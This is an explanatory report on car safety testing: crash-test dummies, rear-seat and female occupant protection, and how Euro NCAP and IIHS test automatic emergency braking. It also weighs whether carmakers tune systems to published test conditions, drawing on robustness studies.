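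The contrast between firms is less certain than it looks from the percentages. When the thesis instead grouped firms by their number of safety patents, the risk of death for people unlike the dummy fell by 1.0 point at firms with few patents and by 2.1 points at firms with many. Only the larger fall was statistically significant, but the estimate of the smaller one was so imprecise that the two may not differ. Dummy-sized people also gained more than others at both kinds of firm. Firms that fix defects early and study measurement may have other advantages, such as bigger engineering budgets, that explain their results.

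The narrow approach also made cars heavier. According to UCLA Anderson Review, firms without a testing culture relied on steel reinforcements and thicker padding, which added about 39 pounds to a car and reduced its fuel economy by about 1 mile per gallon. In the thesis, 39 pounds is the average gain across all firms. The thesis shows a clearer difference between firms in fuel economy, where those with few safety patents lost about 1 mile per gallon and those with many lost almost nothing. Firms with more measurement skill tended to avoid the extra weight, and Wu thinks this is because they could show that lighter, more expensive materials were worth the money.

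### How the back seat fell behind

The government's side-impact test included a dummy in the back seat, but frontal tests in the United States concentrated on the front seats because fewer people ride in the back. *Development of Rear-Seat Occupant Safety Metrics* (Edwards, Jagtap and Jermakian) describes how protection in the front improved as a result, while the rear lagged behind. When IIHS began its moderate overlap frontal test in 1995, only 16% of the vehicles it rated earned a good grade. By 2013 all of them did. By 2008 every new American car had front seat belts with pretensioners, which pull the belt tight as a crash begins, and load limiters, which let some of it out again before the force on the chest becomes too great. Rear belts often had neither. Researchers now consider the rear seat less safe than the front, especially for older adults.

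Carmakers knew how to improve rear belts. Euro NCAP began rating the protection of rear passengers in frontal crashes in 2015, and by 2020 almost all European cars had both devices in the back. In the United States, where nobody rated this until later, IIHS found ordinary rear belts in 17 of 32 vehicles from the 2017 to 2022 model years. Hyundai, Honda and Mazda, which also sell cars in Europe, made some of those 17. The 32 vehicles weren't a random sample, but the contrast suggests that many firms improved rear belts only where a rating depended on it.

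IIHS crashed these vehicles while developing an updated moderate overlap test. The new test kept the original speed and overlap and added a small female dummy behind the driver. The table compares 31 of the vehicles and leaves out one that had only a load limiter.

| Measurement on the rear dummy | Ordinary belts (17 vehicles) | Pretensioner and load limiter (14 vehicles) |
|---|---|---|
| Force in the shoulder belt | 6.0–8.3 kN | 3.4–5.5 kN |
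| Head injury score (reference value 779) | 433–1,393 | 222–598 |
| Neck tension (reference value 2.6 kN) | 1.6–4.3 kN | 1.6–3.2 kN |
| Chest compression (reference value 41 mm) | 20–43 mm | 20–41 mm |

The better belts reduced the forces on the head and neck. In four vehicles, all with ordinary belts, the dummy's head hit the seat in front or passed where the back of that seat had been before the crash.

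The chest readings barely differed, which is a problem because belted rear passengers most often suffer serious injuries to the chest. The dummy has a sensor on its breastbone, and a belt that lies higher on the chest gives a lower reading. If IIHS had graded cars on the raw reading, a carmaker could have improved its score by moving the belt up the dummy's chest without making the belt any gentler. Edwards and colleagues therefore devised a chest index that corrects for the belt's position. They also recommend limiting how far the dummy's head may travel even if it hits nothing, because a larger passenger, or the same passenger in a worse crash, might hit the seat in front.

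The weakness was not confined to the research tests. Large pickups also faltered on back-seat safety when IIHS rated them.

### Dummies that represent women

The dummy IIHS puts in the back seat, the Hybrid III small female, is an old design. The US government already uses it in frontal crash and airbag tests, according to the Federal Register's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy* (2025). Quality Digest reported that the government also added a small female dummy when it later upgraded the side-impact rule Wu studied.

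These dummies represent women mainly in size. NHTSA told Congress that early designers concentrated on a midsize man and then scaled the design down. Vogel (2026) objects that the scaled-down versions lack physical details that distinguish female bodies from male ones. They are also about as big as a small teenager, so they don't represent the size of an average woman.

Wu's results provide little evidence on whether sex matters apart from size. Dummy-sized women gained at least as much from the side-impact rule as dummy-sized men, which suggests that size matters rather than sex, but the data included few such women. The 10% of people with the smallest estimated benefit were mostly women, and the 10% with the largest were mostly men. But the first group's average age was 21 and the second's was 60. Young adults often survive crashes that kill older people, so they had less risk for the rule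 to reduce.

Research on whiplash gives more direct evidence. Svensson (2026), in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, tested average-sized female and male dummies in seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4 in a simulated rear impact at 16 km/h. In real crashes, these seats had protected women's and men's necks to significantly different degrees. The two dummies also moved noticeably differently, and Svensson concludes that a test with one cannot replace a test with the other. The study covers only two seats and only whiplash, which is rarely fatal.

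Women have a higher risk than men of some crash injuries, but far from all. NHTSA compared the two sexes' risks in 150 statistical models of crash injuries. Women's risk was significantly higher in 26% of the models, more often for moderate injuries.

The US government has spent a decade developing a better small female dummy, the THOR-05F, whose shape and response in a crash are based on data on women's bodies. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that NHTSA and the dummy maker Humanetics built three prototypes between 2015 and 2018, and that NHTSA later improved the chest. The government released the design in November 2025. McMurray and McAvoy (2025) reported that the new dummy could replace the older model, which was based almost entirely on a man's body.

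Carmakers can now buy and experiment with the THOR-05F, but their cars don't yet need to do well with it. The U.S. Department of Transportation says it will consider using the dummy in star ratings and compliance tests after publishing a final rule. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* said the dummy would probably first be used in new-car testing in 2027 or 2028. The THOR-05F represents a small woman, so even then a car could do well with it and with the dummy of an average man without anyone having tested how well the car protects a woman of average size.

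## How are automatic braking systems tested, and where could they be tuned to the test?

Tests of automatic emergency braking (AEB) use dummies that walk, run or cycle in front of the car, rather than sit inside it as in a crash test. The best result is that the car never touches them. That result depends heavily on software, which a carmaker can adjust much more easily than the steel in a door pillar.

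### One test from start to finish

In one Euro NCAP scenario, an adult walks into the road from the kerb, always at 5 km/h, as a car approaches. The *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets six speeds for the car, from 10 to 60 km/h, and five impact locations. An impact location is the point on the car's front that would hit the pedestrian if the car did not react, given as a percentage of the car's width from the kerb side. Each pairing of a speed with an impact location is a grid cell, so this scenario has 30 cells by day and 30 at night.

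In Euro NCAP's tests, the laboratory uses a new car. If the carmaker asks, staff first drive it for up to 100 km on town and country roads to calibrate its sensors. They can also do up to ten low-speed runs to check that the system works. If drivers can choose how early the car reacts, staff select the middle setting. The carmaker's representatives may ask for changes to the set-up but may not make any themselves.

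Daytime tests take place on a dry, nearly flat track, in good light and never directly towards the sun. Nothing that could disturb the sensors may stand within five metres of the car's path, and the background must be plain. The pedestrian is a soft, jointed dummy on a moving platform. When a scenario includes another car, the laboratory uses the Global Vehicle Target, which Euro NCAP describes as an inflatable replica.

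Robots steer the test car and hold its speed. When the test uses a crossing pedestrian, it begins half a second after the dummy has reached its walking speed. From then until the car reacts, the car must stay within 5 cm of its planned path and no more than 1 km/h above the set speed, and the dummy must keep to its walking speed within 0.2 km/h. A run outside these limits doesn't count. Nobody touches the brake pedal, and the run ends when the car stops, hits the dummy or no longer has the dummy in its path.

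The score depends on the speed at impact. At 60 km/h, a car that avoids the dummy earns full marks for the cell. It earns 75% if it hits the dummy at up to 10 km/h, 50% at up to 20 km/h and 25% at up to 30 km/h. A faster impact earns nothing. Since 2026 carmakers have predicted these results in advance, and a car passes a test if it does at least as well as its maker predicted, with an allowance of 2 km/h. A car can pass while hitting the dummy at 15 km/h if its maker predicted only half marks. Some scenarios give no partial marks. For example, a car that turns across the path of an oncoming vehicle must avoid the collision to score.

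### From detection to braking

An AEB system has to detect an object, classify it, predict whether the car will hit it and, if so, brake. Most systems use a camera, a radar or both. Radar measures an object's distance and closing speed from the echo of a radio wave. It works in the dark but is poor at telling a person from a signpost. A camera is better at recognising shapes and judging how far to one side something is, but it needs light. In IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark*, the radar-only Volkswagen Taos did about as well at night as by day but was the worst car in the daytime test. The two best cars at night combined radar with a camera.

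The system uses successive measurements to estimate where the object is heading and to calculate the time to collision (TTC), the seconds left before impact if neither the car nor the object changes speed or direction. It warns the driver or brakes when the TTC falls below a set threshold. Anctil, Charlebois and colleagues, in *Automatic Emergency Braking*, cite an estimate that AEB could help with 80% of rear-end, pedestrian and cyclist crashes if it could always stop the car. In practice, they write, poor light, bad roads and the limits of sensors, control units and brakes reduce that figure.

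The car's speed determines how early it must brake. At 60 km/h a car covers 16.7 metres a second. If it brakes at 9 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, its stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 16.7² / (2 × 9) ≈ 15.4 m

At its original speed, the car would cover 15.4 m in about 0.93 s, so it must start braking when the time to collision (TTC) is at least 0.93 s.

The pedestrian walks at 5 km/h (1.39 m/s). If the car is 1.8 m wide, an impact location of 75% means the pedestrian has walked 1.35 m across its front, which takes 0.97 s. At 25%, the pedestrian has walked only 0.45 m. The last column of the table shows what would happen with a simple system that brakes at full force the instant the pedestrian enters the car's path.

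| Impact location | Time in the car's path before impact | Pedestrian's position when braking must start | Impact speed with the simple system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.97 s | 6 cm inside the path | No impact |
| 50% | 0.65 s | 39 cm outside the path | 33 km/h |
| 25% | 0.32 s | 84 cm outside the path | 48 km/h |

The simple system would earn full marks at 75% and none at 50% or 25%. Once the impact point moves 45 cm, from 75% to 50%, the car can avoid the collision only by braking before the pedestrian enters its path, which requires predicting that the pedestrian will keep walking. These figures treat the pedestrian as a point and ignore sensor and brake delays. A delay of a tenth of a second would use up the margin even at 75%.

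Whether the car stops in time also depends on its speed. At 40 km/h it needs only 0.62 s, so the simple system would stop in time at 50% as well. Other scenarios allow less time. An adult who runs out at 8 km/h is in the car's path for only about 0.4 s before an impact at 50%, and parked cars hide a child until late in the approach. Cyclists move faster still, so carmakers need sensors with a wider field of view, as Euro NCAP's *AEB Cyclist* explains.

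Prediction can also produce false positives, meaning warnings or braking when there is no real danger, such as when a pedestrian stops at the kerb. If a car slows by more than 35 km/h in a test at 40 km/h or above, Euro NCAP requires its maker to show that the system rarely produces false positives on the road.

### How Euro NCAP's scenarios multiplied

Euro NCAP's first AEB ratings, in 2014, covered rear-end collisions with other cars. In 2016 it added what it called the three most common urban pedestrian scenarios: an adult walking into the road, an adult running into the road, and a child stepping out from behind a parked car. In 2018 it added cyclists and began placing the replica target car off-centre in some tests. According to Euro NCAP's *AEB Car-to-Car*, it added turning across the path of an oncoming car in 2020, and crossing traffic and head-on collisions in 2023.

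The 2020 changes also covered pedestrians behind a reversing car and pedestrians crossing a road the car is turning into, according to Euro NCAP's *AEB Pedestrian*. In 2023 Euro NCAP introduced seven scenarios with motorcyclists, described in its *AEB / Lane Support Motorcyclist*. Low-speed collisions now have their own protocol, Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions Protocol* (2026), which includes a car door opening in front of a cyclist and a driver pressing the accelerator hard while a child stands in front of the car.

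Each addition tested situations that earlier tests had missed. It also made narrow tuning less attractive, because the 2026 frontal protocol alone has several hundred grid cells, and a system that handles all of them well must be fairly capable in general. But most of the cells use the same few targets, clear surroundings and steady walking or riding speeds, and adding more cells of the same kind doesn't make those conditions more varied.

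### IIHS's tests with vehicles

IIHS's first AEB test, which ran from 2013 to 2022, was much simpler. A car approached a stationary replica car at 20 and 40 km/h. IIHS dropped the test once virtually all new vehicles did well. IIHS's *Original front crash prevention* attributes these results largely to a voluntary pledge by carmakers to fit AEB.

Automatic braking systems had to do little to meet the pledge. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system qualified if it slowed the car by 16 km/h in either of the two tests, or by 8 km/h in both. Its warnings also had to meet some timing requirements. A federal rule will require much more from 2029, including avoiding other vehicles at up to 100 km/h, but NHTSA is seeking to delay it until 2031.

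In 2024 IIHS replaced its old test with one in which an engineer drives the car at 50, 60 or 70 km/h towards one of three stationary targets: a replica car, a replica motorcycle or a real semitrailer. The car and motorcycle targets are placed first in the centre of the lane and then a quarter of the test car's width to one side (IIHS, *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Front Crash Prevention 2.0 Test Protocol*, 2025). IIHS picks the side at random, a precaution it also took in its roof strength test but not in its small overlap crash test. With the trailer, it tests only the warning, and the engineer steers away.

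Each combination of speed and position gets three runs. Braking earns up to 36 points, based on the average speed reduction, and warnings at least 2.1 seconds before impact earn up to 18. A good grade requires 49 of the 54 points, and an acceptable one requires 37. A car that earned every other point but didn't brake for the motorcycle would score 36, so a system that brakes only for cars can't earn an acceptable grade.

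By the end of 2022, every vehicle was earning the top rating in the old test. Of the first ten small SUVs in the new test, only the Subaru Forester earned a good grade, and four were rated poor (IIHS, 2024). The drop doesn't show that carmakers had tuned their systems to the old test, because the new one is far harder. Even the vehicles with a marginal grade did better than the old top rating had required.

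Ten months later the results were much better, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025). IIHS published newer figures in March 2026 and the first grades for cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups in October 2026.

| Date of results | Vehicles | Share rated good or acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | First 10 small SUVs | 3 of 10 |
| February 2025 | 30 vehicles of many types | 22 of 30 |
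| March 2026 | 85 vehicles from model year 2025 | More than 70% |
| March 2026 | 2026 models tested so far | More than 77% |
| October 2026 | 11 cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups | 2 of 11 |

The first two rows probably overstate the improvement because the first ten vehicles were all small SUVs, while the next 30 included many luxury models. Only the Forester was in both groups. Still, IIHS did not make the test a condition of its Top Safety Pick+ award until 2026, so many vehicles did well before an award depended on it, though their makers may have expected the requirement.

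Seven of the 11 vans and pickups were rated poor, two of them because they had no AEB. This fits the idea that carmakers improve what testers grade, but these vehicles also differ from cars in other ways.

The motorcycle was the hardest target for both cars and vans. In the February 2025 group, every vehicle rated poor hit the motorcycle in the 50 km/h test when it stood in the centre of the lane. The vehicles rated acceptable all hit it in the 70 km/h test, some at impact speeds above 40 km/h.

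### IIHS's pedestrian tests by day and night

IIHS's *Front crash prevention* describes three pedestrian scenarios. In the first, a child runs out from behind parked vehicles during the day. In the second, an adult crosses the road at night. The car approaches at about 20 and 40 km/h in both. In the third, an adult stands near the edge of the lane at night, facing away from the car, which approaches at about 40 and 60 km/h. IIHS runs each night test once with low beams and once with high beams. The two crossing scenarios count for more because such crashes are the most common.

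IIHS rated pedestrian systems only in daylight from 2019 until 2022, when it added a separate night rating. It combined the two ratings in 2024. Before adding the night rating, IIHS tested a small group of vehicles in the dark. Except for the radar-only Taos, vehicles that would have been rated superior by day generally fell one level, to advanced, with high beams and two levels, to basic, with low beams.

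The first official night grades showed a similar weakness. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports that, with high beams on, most vehicles rated advanced avoided the dummy in all but the fastest scenario, but they struggled with low beams. Some vehicles that got no credit barely slowed.

The night results show that the old rating missed poor performance in the dark, but they are weak evidence of deliberate tuning. A carmaker could have produced these results by designing for the daylight rating, or by trying its best with a camera that worked poorly in the dark. The few vehicles that earned a superior rating at night included the Toyota Camry and Nissan Pathfinder, so ordinary models could do well in the dark.

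The Top Safety Pick+ award requires a good pedestrian grade, and 45 cars had won it by March 2026. Of the 11 vans and pickups, two were rated good, three acceptable, four marginal and two poor. Several of them had more trouble with the child dummy by day than with the adult dummy at night. Their sensors sit near the rear-view mirror, above a tall bonnet. In some runs the system detected the child dummy at a distance but lost it as the vehicle got closer, which tests using only an adult dummy would not have revealed.

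### Where a carmaker could tune the system

Carmakers know the test speeds months in advance. The first version of Euro NCAP's 2026 frontal protocol is dated March 2025, ten months before the tests took effect, and anyone can download simulation files for Euro NCAP's scenarios. A carmaker could check its braking system only at the listed speeds.

On average, AEB systems have also worked outside the tested scenarios. IIHS estimates that its old tests at 20 and 40 km/h represented less than 3% of the police-reported front-to-rear crashes that AEB might prevent, so systems that worked only in those scenarios could have prevented 3% at most. But several studies found that vehicles with AEB had 34% to 50% fewer front-to-rear crashes than similar vehicles without it.

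An average can hide weak systems, though. In the new test, the Chevrolet Equinox slowed only modestly for the replica car at 50 km/h, 10 km/h above the old test's top speed. Tuning the system to the old test could explain a drop in performance so close to that speed, but so could a cheap sensor with a short range.

The targets are standard products, so carmakers can practise with the same ones the testers use. AB Dynamics' *Soft Pedestrian 360 Child approved by Euro NCAP* (2026) describes a soft child dummy with a child's gait and materials tuned to reflect radar and lidar (laser ranging) realistically. The danger is that a system learns to recognise the targets better than the real people or objects they represent.

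*The Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Kidd, Anctil and Charlebois, 2024) compares how five car models responded to real vehicles and to replicas, though it covers only warnings, not braking. All five had the top rating in IIHS's old test. They gave a warning in about nine out of ten runs at the standard replica car and did equally well with most real cars, according to IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023). These five systems therefore show little sign of having been tuned to the replica.

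The automatic braking systems tested did worse with vehicle types that the old test left out. They warned drivers in only about seven out of ten runs at the motorcycle replicas, and in fewer than eight out of ten at a school bus, a fire engine and two trailers. The same weakness appears on the road, where vehicles with these systems had 53% fewer rear-end crashes with other passenger vehicles but only 41% fewer with motorcycles and 38% fewer with larger trucks.

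This coverage gap need not result from tuning, because a motorcycle's narrow shape makes it harder to detect. Kidd and colleagues also found that two replicas of the same type of vehicle did not always produce equivalent results. Some systems may therefore respond to details of a replica that don't matter on the road, which would make tuning possible but wouldn't show that anyone has done it.

The protocols' clean surroundings and fixed timing make tuning possible, but they don't show that carmakers do it. Engineers could set a system to brake readily for a lone figure against a plain background, even if it did worse among street furniture and other people. If the dummy always walks at 5 km/h, they could also fit the system's predictions of pedestrian movement to that speed. Auto Express reported that Euro NCAP would start varying its scenarios in 2026 to find out how sensitive systems are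 to the changes.

The minimum warning time is another fixed number carmakers can aim for. IIHS gives no partial credit, so a warning 2.1 seconds before impact earns full points and one at 2.0 seconds earns none. A carmaker could gain points by moving every warning slightly earlier, whether or not drivers benefited. Some vans and pickups slowed enough in most tests but lost points for late warnings, so their makers have an incentive to do this. The grades can't show whether any carmaker has set its warnings for the score.

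The drive of up to 100 km before the tests is also only a possible weak point. Some systems need time on the road to calibrate their sensors, and IIHS also follows the carmaker's own procedure when a system needs one. A carmaker whose software used this preparation to recognise a test would be committing fraud, which goes beyond tuning.

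## Do high-scoring systems still work when the test is slightly changed?

In about 2022, Euro NCAP began experimenting with small changes to its driver assistance tests to see whether cars that did well in the standard conditions still did well outside them. In some cars, adding just a few traffic cones greatly weakened the braking.

### Euro NCAP's altered tests

Adriano Palao, Euro NCAP's technical manager for driver assistance, accused some carmakers of "sub-optimising their systems to perform well in our tests" and credited others with designing for real roads, but he didn't name any of them. He told Auto Express in 2025 that the research began by asking what happens if the car moves slightly to the left or right, or if another car stands next to the target. Palao said these small variations had "a tremendous effect" on performance. He also acknowledged that the rating encourages such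 tuning, because there is a formula for five stars and "everyone knows how to do it".

In a 2026 conference paper, *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues report on tests of four unnamed cars in altered versions of two standard scenarios. In one, an adult crosses the road from the far side. The table lists the changes to that scenario, with a rough judgement of whether each makes the car's task harder.

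| What changed | Variations | Is the task harder? |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Speed bump across all or half of the car's path; parked car on the near side; roadside object; cones; stopped car facing the other way | Not much, if the pedestrian stays in view |
| Clothing | High-visibility jacket; dark dress | Easier with the jacket, perhaps harder with the dress |
| People | Two pedestrians together; legs held still; jogging on the spot | Two people should be easier to see than one; the others are hard to judge |
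| View | Stationary cyclist hiding part of the pedestrian | Yes |
| Car's path | Steering from side to side by about 0.2 or 0.4 m | Somewhat |

In the other scenario, the car approaches a stationary replica car from behind. The researchers added many of the same objects and steering movements, and also turned the replica by 45, 135 or 180 degrees.

The researchers graded each car on each variation by how often its performance got worse: in no runs, fewer than half, more than half or all of them. They don't give impact speeds or the number of runs, so the grades don't show how much worse a car did.

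According to the paper's discussion, some systems that scored well in the standard scenarios braked much less after simple changes. Examples include a car parked on the near side while a cyclist crossed from the far side, cones along the car's path, and objects or vehicles that partly hid a pedestrian. For certain cars, turning the target slightly or rearranging the scene also had a disproportionately large effect.

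Other changes affected performance less. Systems that did well in the standard scenarios generally still did well when the speed or impact location changed moderately. They began to do worse when they had less time to react, for instance when a pedestrian emerged from behind an obstacle and the impact location was only 25% of the way across the car.

Lane support was also fairly stable, and most systems coped with small changes in the car's path or the shape of the lane. Performance dropped most in tests where the car drifts towards another vehicle and must steer back. When the researchers moved the point where an oncoming car would hit, the system had to recognise that car earlier and from further away. They could not systematically measure the effects of darkness or different lane markings, so lane support may be less reliable than it was in these tests.

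Some low-speed systems also reached their limits. A car may rely on a rear-corner radar to stop someone from opening a door into a cyclist's path, and a vehicle parked nearby can partly block that radar.

Palao and colleagues conclude that carmakers can optimise systems for a narrow set of test conditions without making them as reliable in other conditions. They were also explaining why Euro NCAP had added such variations to its 2026 ratings, so they had an interest in finding a problem. They describe the early research as exploratory and qualitative, and four cars are too few to show how common the weakness is.

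### How often do real crashes look like the altered tests?

A weakness around cones or parked cars matters more if real crashes happen in similar surroundings. As part of the Swedish project VERDAS, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues studied this for pedestrians in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, using crash records mainly from Germany and Sweden. The team included employees of Toyota and Volvo.

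In the most common pedestrian crash, the car drives straight ahead while the pedestrian crosses its path. Such crashes made up 52–69% of all car-pedestrian crashes and 63–82% of the fatal ones, depending on the database. The standard tests therefore represent an important kind of crash, but they usually leave out the surroundings in which it happens.

The researchers examined 140 of these crashes in detail, using photographs, witness statements, reconstructions and images from the cars' own cameras. In 124 of them, the scene contained posts, fences, bins or similar objects, while the other 16 resembled the clean surroundings of a test track. The pedestrian was wholly or partly hidden in 67 cases, most often by a moving, stopped or parked vehicle.

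These figures don't show that posts or bins caused any of the crashes. Most streets have them, and the researchers had no comparison group of cases in which AEB had prevented a crash. They also did not pick the 140 cases at random. In at least 52 cases the car had driver assistance designed to protect pedestrians or cyclists, but many of the others involved older cars.

Pedestrians also move less regularly than dummies. At a crossing in Stockholm, people typically slowed as they approached the road and sped up just before stepping into it, while a test dummy keeps a steady speed. At a crossing in Norway, many people cut across at an angle. In reconstructed German crashes, pedestrians' speeds at impact varied widely and averaged about 7 km/h, compared with 5 km/h for the walking adult in Euro NCAP's tests.

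The VERDAS project proposed adding a row of bollards or a traffic sign in front of the pedestrian's path. Euro NCAP included these scenarios in its 2026 protocol, according to *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance (VERDAS)*, which project members wrote for Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that funded them. The project also ran track tests of three systems already on the market in its altered scenarios, but Petersson and colleagues leave those results to the project's final report.

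### When reflective clothing makes a pedestrian harder to detect

IIHS varied pedestrian clothing more than Euro NCAP did and published results for named cars. Its standard pedestrian dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, according to Carrier Management (2025). Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, dressed an adult dummy in four outfits: all black, all white, black with a reflective running jacket, and black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Strips in these places help human drivers spot pedestrians at night by highlighting their walking movements.

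The dummy crossed the road at night in front of three small SUVs from 2023, each travelling at 40 km/h. It came from the near side in some runs and the far side in others, and the impact location was always 25%. Lighting at the crossing averaged 0, 10 or 20 lux, and the US Federal Highway Administration recommends 20. The table gives the average reduction in speed before impact, where 100% means the car didn't hit the dummy. The cars used low beams in every row except the second.

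| Clothing and street lighting | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no lighting | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black, no lighting, high beams | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Black, 20 lux | Some slowing | 84% | 100% |
| White, 20 lux | More than 40% | About 34% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket, 20 lux | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips, any lighting | 0% | 0% | 100% in all but one run |

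Over all 167 runs, the CR-V hit the dummy 84% of the time and the CX-5 88%. The Forester hit it once. The CR-V and CX-5 performed poorly in the dark whatever the dummy wore, so their totals overstate the effect of clothing.

With street lighting at 20 lux, the CX-5 slowed by 84% before reaching a dummy in black. When the researchers added reflective strips to the black clothing, it didn't slow at all. The CR-V slowed for black or white clothing under street lighting but never for the jacket or the strips. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have seen the strips as separate shapes instead of a complete person. They call the finding concerning because road workers and emergency crews wear similar strips. Those strips are usually on bright fabric, though, which the study didn't test.

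Before the study, IIHS had rated the Forester superior at night and the CR-V advanced, its second-highest grade. It hadn't rated the CX-5. Buyers couldn't tell from the CR-V's grade how the car would respond to someone in reflective clothing. The Forester, which had the higher grade, performed much more consistently, so a good score can reflect a system that also works outside the test.

Kidd and Spivey warn that the detailed specifications for test dummies may encourage carmakers to design systems too narrowly. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it. They used three cars and no more than three runs in each condition, and did not test for statistical significance. They also did not look at how Honda or Mazda had developed their systems.

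### Trailers, tyres and pallets

Other studies replaced the standard target. Euro NCAP (2026) drove cars equipped with both a camera and radar at its standard replica car, and then at the backs of real trailers and of protective vehicles used at roadworks. The cars detected the replica every time, but in several cases they detected the real vehicles less often. Curtain-sided trailers caused problems, as did skeletal trailers, which are little more than an open frame.

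Euro NCAP doesn't give detection rates or name the cars. It says the latest systems did much better, and presents detection as a weakness of "some older" ones. Its main aim was to persuade governments to require stronger guards that stop cars from sliding under trailers. It estimates that up to about 400 people a year die in such crashes in the EU and the UK.

Kidd, Anctil and Charlebois had found that five other systems warned of most real cars as reliably as of a replica, but less reliably of trailers. If the same applies here, these systems had a perfect record with the replica and a weaker one with trailers because they had learned to recognise cars in general and struggled with a kind of vehicle that the test left out. The difference would then reflect a gap in the test's coverage rather than an effort by carmakers to teach their systems to recognise the replica.

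The insurer Swiss Re found a wider gap in 2023. *Performance assessment of ADAS in a representative subset of critical traffic situations* (Di Lillo, Triscari and colleagues, 2024) describes eight months of tests on 12 production models and one prototype. Swiss Re chose the cars because it expected them to be among the safest, and each had the latest safety equipment. The makes included BMW, Ford, Honda, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla, Toyota and Volkswagen, but the results don't name the individual cars.

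In Swiss Re's tests, cars approached a stationary replica at 55 to 125 km/h, compared with 10 to 80 km/h in the Euro NCAP protocol of the time. Swiss Re also added more night tests and new obstacles, including a wooden pallet and a tyre. It raised the speed by 10 km/h at a time until the system failed to respond.

None of the 12 production cars earned any points with the pallets and tyres. Di Lillo and colleagues say this is because organisations like Euro NCAP don't test for them. That may be part of the reason, but carmakers also have to keep their cars from braking hard for every small object on a motorway.

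The cars' results differed enormously with more familiar targets. One production car scored no points in the tests with other cars. Two others didn't prevent any collisions with pedestrians or other vulnerable road users, and one of them didn't reduce the severity of any impact either. These are poor results for models chosen as likely top performers, but much of the difficulty came from speed. With the same braking, a car needs about 2.4 times as much distance to stop from 125 km/h as from 80 km/h.

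The prototype, which relied entirely on lidar, was the only car to score with the pallets and tyres, and it prevented the most collisions overall. Luminar, a company that makes lidar sensors, funded the study but, according to the paper, had no part in the design, analysis or writing. The comparison also favours a prototype because its engineers can set it to brake very readily without yet worrying about annoying customers, and Swiss Re didn't measure false positives.

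The campaign also used only one valid run for each setting. In about 43% of tests the driver steered away to avoid damage, so the researchers calculated the impact speed instead of measuring it. The results are therefore better evidence of large differences between cars than of their exact ranking.

### Tuning, a harder task or a fragile system?

A car may do worse in an altered test even if its maker didn't tune it to the original. The altered test may be harder, or the system may cope badly with small changes of any kind.

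A change that sounds small can make a test much harder. Euro NCAP's working plans for 2026 included raising the adult pedestrian's speed in the near-side test from 5 km/h to up to 8 km/h. At 8 km/h, a pedestrian hit by the centre of a 1.8 m wide car has been in its path for 0.41 seconds, down from 0.65 seconds at 5 km/h. Steering the same car 0.4 m to one side moves the point of impact by 22% of the car's width, almost the distance from the centre to the 25% mark.

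One of Euro NCAP's main findings, reported by Palao and colleagues, is that changes to the target's speed, direction or starting position reduced performance more often than changes to its appearance or surroundings. Changes to speed, direction or position can leave the car less time to react, so the drop in performance is weak evidence that systems were tuned to the test. The finding also has little published support. The paper they cite for it, Petersson and colleagues' study of crash records, gives no track results.

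Adding cones, or a parked car that doesn't block the view, leaves the timing and the impact location unchanged but could still confuse the sensors. To check this, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues fitted a typical camera and radar to a saloon and compared what the sensors detected with the target's true position (*Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*). This clutter had no significant effect on the camera and only a small effect on the radar's estimates of distance. Darkness badly affected the camera, and turning the target made it harder to detect from more than 100 m away.

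If the sensors can still see the target, a drop in braking probably comes from the software that decides what to do. This supports the view that braking dropped around Euro NCAP's cones and parked cars for some reason other than the task being harder. The support is limited because Perez and colleagues tested one camera and one radar, used only vehicles as targets, and did not test the cars in Euro NCAP's research.

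A carmaker might have an honest reason to make a system brake less readily around clutter, where false positives may be more likely. But the score would still overstate how well the system works on most roads, because the test track is empty.

Changes that should make detection easier are more revealing, because a harder task can't explain a failure. IIHS's test with reflective clothing comes closest to this. Euro NCAP's high-visibility jacket was a similar check, but Palao and colleagues published only coarse grades for it. However, clothing that helps a human driver may not help a camera.

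A system may also fail a changed test because of the dummy. Perez and colleagues did not vary the target's appearance because carmakers train their systems to recognise real people and vehicles, and an altered dummy might no longer look like either. This objection applies to reflective strips on a dummy, but not to Euro NCAP's real trailers.

The Forester avoided the dummy in almost every condition, which the CR-V and CX-5 could not do, so the task was feasible for an ordinary SUV from 2023. Swiss Re's results suggest that the type of sensor doesn't explain all such differences. Swiss Re estimated that, on European roads, two of the cars with one front radar and a camera would prevent about ten times as many collisions with other cars as two others with the same types of sensor. The sensors may have differed in quality, but software probably accounts for much of the gap.

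None of this shows whether a system was tuned to the test or is simply fragile. Testers could investigate this by checking whether the system performs best at the published condition. A system with limited abilities should improve when the test gets easier, for instance when the pedestrian walks at 4 km/h and spends 0.81 seconds in the car's path. A system tuned to 5 km/h might get worse at both 4 and 6 km/h. Euro NCAP's scenario with a braking car in front would also have suited this check, because until 2026 it had only four fixed versions, all with the same speeds and impact location.

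Another check is to count how many cars fail each version. Suppose every car is fragile, with a 30% chance of failing any version of a test, including the published one. Four cars would still all pass the published version 24% of the time (0.7⁴), so a sample of four, like Euro NCAP's, can't rule out luck. With 20 cars, the chance is below 0.1%. If all 20 passed the published version and about six failed each equally difficult alternative, carmakers must have given the published version special attention. The testers would have to choose the cars without looking at their scores, since a sample of high scorers would show the same pattern even without that attention.

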